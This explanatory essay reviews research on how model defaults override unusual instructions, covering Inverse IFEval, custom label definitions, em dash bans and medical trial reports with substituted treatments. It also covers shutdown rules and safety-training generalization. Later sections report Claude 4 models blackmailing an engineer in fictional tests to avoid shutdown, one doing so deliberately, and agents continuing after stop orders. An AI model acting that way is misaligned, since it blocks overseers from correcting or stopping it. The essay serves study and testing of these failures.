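*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for the opposite of what models usually do. The name refers to IFEval, a common test of ordinary instructions. The researchers listed habits they had noticed in the example answers people write for post-training, such as adding comments to code, and reversed each one. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced more, and people reviewed the results. Language models also graded the answers, and after some tuning their grades matched human-checked ones 98% of the time.

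The table shows scores on the English questions, in percent. Qwen3-235B has one version that answers directly and another that reasons first.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Average of 22 models | o3 | Qwen3-235B, direct | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the question | A multiple-choice question with no right option | 35 | 57 | 35 | 6 |
| Deliberate flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 60 | 88 | 36 | 57 |
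| Code without comments | Write a database command and add no comments | 78 | 83 | 85 | 80 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 45 | 68 | 22 | 58 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right | 59 | 79 | 22 | 58 |
| Misleading resemblance | Two runners with different speeds finish a 400-metre path. How far did each run? | 54 | 71 | 47 | 40 |
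| Changed instructions | Ignore the earlier questions and answer only the last one | 63 | 85 | 59 | 65 |
| Answering from a false text | Answer only from a passage that credits H. G. Wells with a Sherlock Holmes novel | 70 | 82 | 52 | 69 |

Overall English scores ranged from 30.4% for a smaller Qwen model that answers directly to 75.7% for o3. Zhang, Lei and colleagues emphasize that reasoning helped, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored higher overall (54.2% against 40.3%). But it did worse on three of the eight kinds, and much worse at pointing out that a question has no right answer.

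A question that omits the correct answer from its options tests something different from the other questions. Claude 4 Opus calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams. It had the right answer but arguably followed the question's format too closely. It would have done better to tell the user that the options were wrong.

The scores also combine default errors with ordinary mistakes. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, made a clear default error when it answered five easy questions correctly although the prompt allowed only one correct answer. Claude 4 Opus, asked for three typos in a sentence, made four. This is a counting mistake, since defaulting to correct spelling would have produced too few typos.

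Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to post-training, because the people who write example answers aim for accurate, tidy and readable text. This is plausible for formatting and code comments, since plenty of code on the Internet has no comments. It is less clear for deliberately wrong answers, because in pretraining text, too, "Tokyo" presumably follows questions about Japan's capital far more often than any wrong answer does. The researchers tested all 22 models only after post-training, so the results can't separate its effects from those of pretraining.

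The models probably had the ability to follow the instructions they failed on. When the researchers took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions are not necessarily useful in themselves and compare them to IQ test problems. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 fail.

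### Labels that follow someone else's definition

Companies and researchers use language models to label large collections of text, and a category rarely means the same thing in every project. One project may use "toxic" only for attacks on ethnic or religious groups, while another uses it for any disruptive behavior in a game. Users are entitled to have the model apply the definition they supply.

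In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label 1,000 comments from each of five datasets. The models first received only the name of the category, then the dataset's official definition, a few labelled examples, or both. The definition alone raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

The models responded to the definition, changing 11.3% of the labels, but many of the changes introduced errors. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the definition must have corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong.

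Overall, prompts with extra information corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Extra information corrected 51.8% of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. In a separate test, three successive prompts that added examples, the definition and a request to reconsider corrected just 18.7% of the errors.

To test whether a model's usual understanding of the category was responsible, Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how close in meaning the explanation was to the official definition. After they adjusted for differences between datasets, closeness correlated with accuracy at 0.41. The ability to recite the comments was not associated with higher accuracy. These results support their explanation, but a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only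 about 17% of the remaining variation, and the researchers did not test whether changing a model's understanding would change its accuracy.

They swapped the definitions between datasets. The share of comments the models labelled positive was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with two narrow definitions of hate speech, and 13 points too high with the broadest definition of gaming toxicity. So a definition can considerably change how broadly a model applies a category, even while many individual errors remain. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the prompt contained, so it can't be used to detect a wrong one.

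Some of the lasting errors may not be overrides, because the answer key comes from human annotators, who may not have followed the written definition exactly. One swapped definition produced higher accuracy than the official ones, 82.6% against 82.0%. The models, which included Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, were also fairly old by 2026.

### A ban on one punctuation mark

The em dash, the long dash that can replace a comma or a colon, became a well-known sign of chatbot text. Users who disliked it often found that chatbots kept using it after being told not to. Banning the dash is a convenient way to test whether pretraining frequency overrides instructions because the rule is clear, nearly every model can write without the dash, and a program can count the violations.

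In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. One version of the prompt gave no rules about style. Another banned headings, lists and other formatting, and a third also banned em dashes by name. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules about style | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
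| Formatting banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Formatting and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When told not to use dashes, GPT-4.1 removed about two-thirds of them. In essays of about 5,000 words, it still used 6.97 per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.23 in eight published essays by people. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly as strong a habit as DeepSeek V3 but obeyed the ban completely. Similarly, some image generators favour 10:10 on clocks but still draw the time the user requests.

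Such rules are harder to keep in long texts. Suppose an essay has 50 places where a dash would fit, and a model avoids the dash 98% of the time. Only about 36% of its essays will contain no dashes (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). Forbidding something throughout a document therefore requires much greater reliability than a question with one answer.

Freeburg traces the em dash habit to Markdown, a notation for headings and lists that is common in pretraining text and uses dashes as dividers. In this account, post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. The evidence is better for the role of post-training than for that of Markdown. The only model that Freeburg could test before post-training, the small Llama 3.1 8B, used four em dashes in 8,186 words, far below the human average. After post-training it used none, while models from other companies used many.

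A developer can later weaken a stubborn default. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported that ChatGPT used to ignore instructions to avoid em dashes. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would comply if users put the rule in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* cautioned that a request in the chat itself might still fail. Altman did not explain how OpenAI had made the change.

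Freeburg ran the tests a few months later and put the ban in the prompt, so GPT-4.1's violations don't contradict the announcement. GPT-5.4, a newer model, obeyed the ban in the prompt too.

### When following the text is the mistake

In the cases so far, the person giving the direction would want the model to follow it instead of its default. A default can also protect people, for instance when a model reads that a poison cures high blood pressure. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* with 203 clinical questions about whether a treatment worked better than an alternative.

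Each question came with reports of real trials. The researchers replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

Without the trial reports, the models often answered "uncertain" about the strange treatments. With the reports, they answered largely as they did for the real treatments. None refused. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the strange treatments than for the real ones.

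The models' written reasoning seldom contained objections either. When a prompt included trial reports about a toxic substance, up to 80% of answers gave no indication that anything was wrong. One model explained away a SIM card as a flat and perhaps absorbable material. Mo and colleagues also had another model flag implausible evidence in advance, but this only slightly helped the two small models they tested.

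In one case, "toaster" replaced the name of the treatment in trial reports given to Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe of the model's internal representations classified the word as an everyday object at first, but as a medical treatment after about six mentions in the reports. The same number of mentions among random medical sentences did not have this effect. The change is consistent with the model's answers, although a probe can't show that the model used this information.

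The models probably set aside what they had learned so readily because the trial reports were long, consistent and full of references to the false treatment. An unusual instruction, by contrast, is often a single sentence. The models' existing knowledge also didn't point to an obvious answer, since none of the four options was "a toaster is not a treatment".

The test results are less concerning for some replacements than for others. New drugs have unfamiliar names, so it is reasonable for a model to accept trial results about an invented word. The prompts also asked what the outcome was "given these studies", so a model that answers "higher" may be reporting the studies correctly. The answers about mustard gas were a problem because they lacked a warning. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know where the boundary between following the text and protecting the user should be.

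Their test and *Inverse IFEval* reward opposite responses to similar prompts. In the Sherlock Holmes question, the model must accept a false statement without correcting it, while in the medical questions it fails if it accepts the false statement. Training a model to rely more on the prompt could therefore improve one score and worsen the other. But models that kept the original diagnosis after the decisive symptoms had changed needed to rely on the prompt more.

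### Obeying, asking or flagging

A model can obey an unusual direction, give the default answer, or ask what the user meant. We can compare these by their expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user means the direction as written, *a* the cost of obeying it if the user does not, *b* the cost of giving the default if the user does, and *q* the cost of asking. The expected costs are then

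obeying: (1 − *p*) × *a*; giving the default: *p* × *b*; asking: *q*.

Suppose a user bans em dashes, with *p* = 0.99, *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *q* = 1. The expected loss is 0.01 for obeying, 4.95 for giving the default and 1 for asking, so the model should obey. Now suppose a nurse enters a dose ten times the usual one, with *p* = 0.9, *a* = 1,000, *b* = 50 and *q* = 1. The expected loss is 100 for obeying, 45 for silently substituting the usual dose and 1 for asking, so the model should check with the nurse, even though the nurse probably meant the number. These values are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them roughly.

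*p* depends on how clear the direction is, so it is lower for one changed word in a riddle than for a full sentence about the number base. The source matters in a different way, because only some sources have the authority to set a rule. A company can decide what counts as toxic on its own website. A trial report or web page can inform the model but has no authority to instruct it.

Flagging is often the best compromise when a person will read the result. The model could summarize the trials, for example, and warn that mustard gas is a poison. This works less well when a model acts on its own, because a note about deleted files does not restore them. If the model asks instead and nobody is available to reply, the whole task has to wait.

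All of this assumes that the model notices the conflict, and the evidence suggests that older models often did not. They averaged 35% on questions that needed correcting, rarely objected to toxic treatments, and sometimes answered the original version of a puzzle without mentioning that the user's version was different.

### Directions that matter for safety

Some unusual directions concern human control of the model itself. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep humans in meaningful control of its AI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) linked the draft to growing concern across the industry. The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft invited comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's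 new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

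Research on default errors gives a reason to test such rules carefully. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers want models to follow some directions that are rare in human text, such as abandoning a nearly finished task because of a minor rule.
2. Models follow rare directions less reliably than common ones when a strong default competes with them.
3. Further training does not completely remove this difference.
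4. Ordinary tests of instruction following would not reveal what remains.

If all four are true, developers need separate tests for these rules and can't rely on a model's general score.

The directions may not be rare. Human text contains plenty of orders to stop, from fire drills to the rules of sports, and people usually obey them. It seems less common for an assistant to leave a job undone when it could finish by bending a rule slightly, but someone would have to count such cases in pretraining text to be sure.

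There is good evidence that models follow rare directions less reliably in some tasks, such as shift ciphers and sums in unusual bases. But the effect varies a lot in size, and the best recent models show little of it on some tests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions rather than acting over a long task.

General scores can mislead. The version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. The remaining premise, about further training, is the most disputed.

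### How far safety training carries over

Developers train models directly on rules about safety and human control, so a direction that is rare on the Internet may be common in a model's training as a whole. If this training works in every situation, it no longer matters that the direction is rare in human text.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where safety training was not enough. In fictional tests, models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests let them use tools such as email.

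Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this gap was largely responsible. Where safety training was limited, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Additional training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories did not resemble the tests.

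The researchers then compared several kinds of training. About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehavior on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. A much smaller set of chats in which the model only advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, so the training carried over to a quite different situation.

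Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in a blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate on the test was near zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its good test score was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another influence on how models generalize from their training. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how a model should behave. Two models later trained on the same examples of good behavior could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

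Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over a long way and some does not, and they caution that they tested a limited set of situations, mainly with smaller models. Lindsey's statement is about how often the problem occurs, not whether it can be avoided. Together, the assessments make it unsafe to assume that a model will follow a rule in a new situation just because it learned the rule in training. That supports separate tests, though it does not show that rare wording or rare situations will cause any particular model to fail.

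### Lapses and deliberate disobedience

The blackmail tests do not measure default errors like those in base-9 sums. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, weighed this against its assigned goal, and went ahead. That is deliberate disobedience, whereas in a default error the model accepts the rule but takes the usual next step anyway, as GPT-4.1 presumably did with em dashes.

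A lapse and a deliberate refusal can both start from what a model learned in pretraining, and an agent that keeps working after an order to stop may do the same damage in either case. They call for different remedies, though. Repeating the rule shortly before the decision might prevent a lapse, but it may not change the decision of a model that has already considered the rule and rejected it.

The closest evidence on whether models lapse when told to stop comes from prompts in *Inverse IFEval* that change their instructions partway through. In one, Claude 4 Opus was told to write a summary, then told to ignore that and repeat a later passage with three emojis added. It wrote the summary anyway. It had no apparent reason to disobey, so this looks like a lapse, but both instructions came in a single prompt, so the model was not interrupted in the middle of a task.

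None of these studies tests whether agents disobey orders to stop because such orders are rare in their training text. A direct test could give an agent the same harmless task many times, interrupt it with equally clear orders in either common or rare wording, and check that it understands both. If the agent ignored only the order in rare wording, and did so no more often when finishing the task mattered more to its goal, the disobedience would more likely be a lapse. If it disobeyed more often when finishing mattered more, regardless of the wording, the disobedience would more likely be deliberate.
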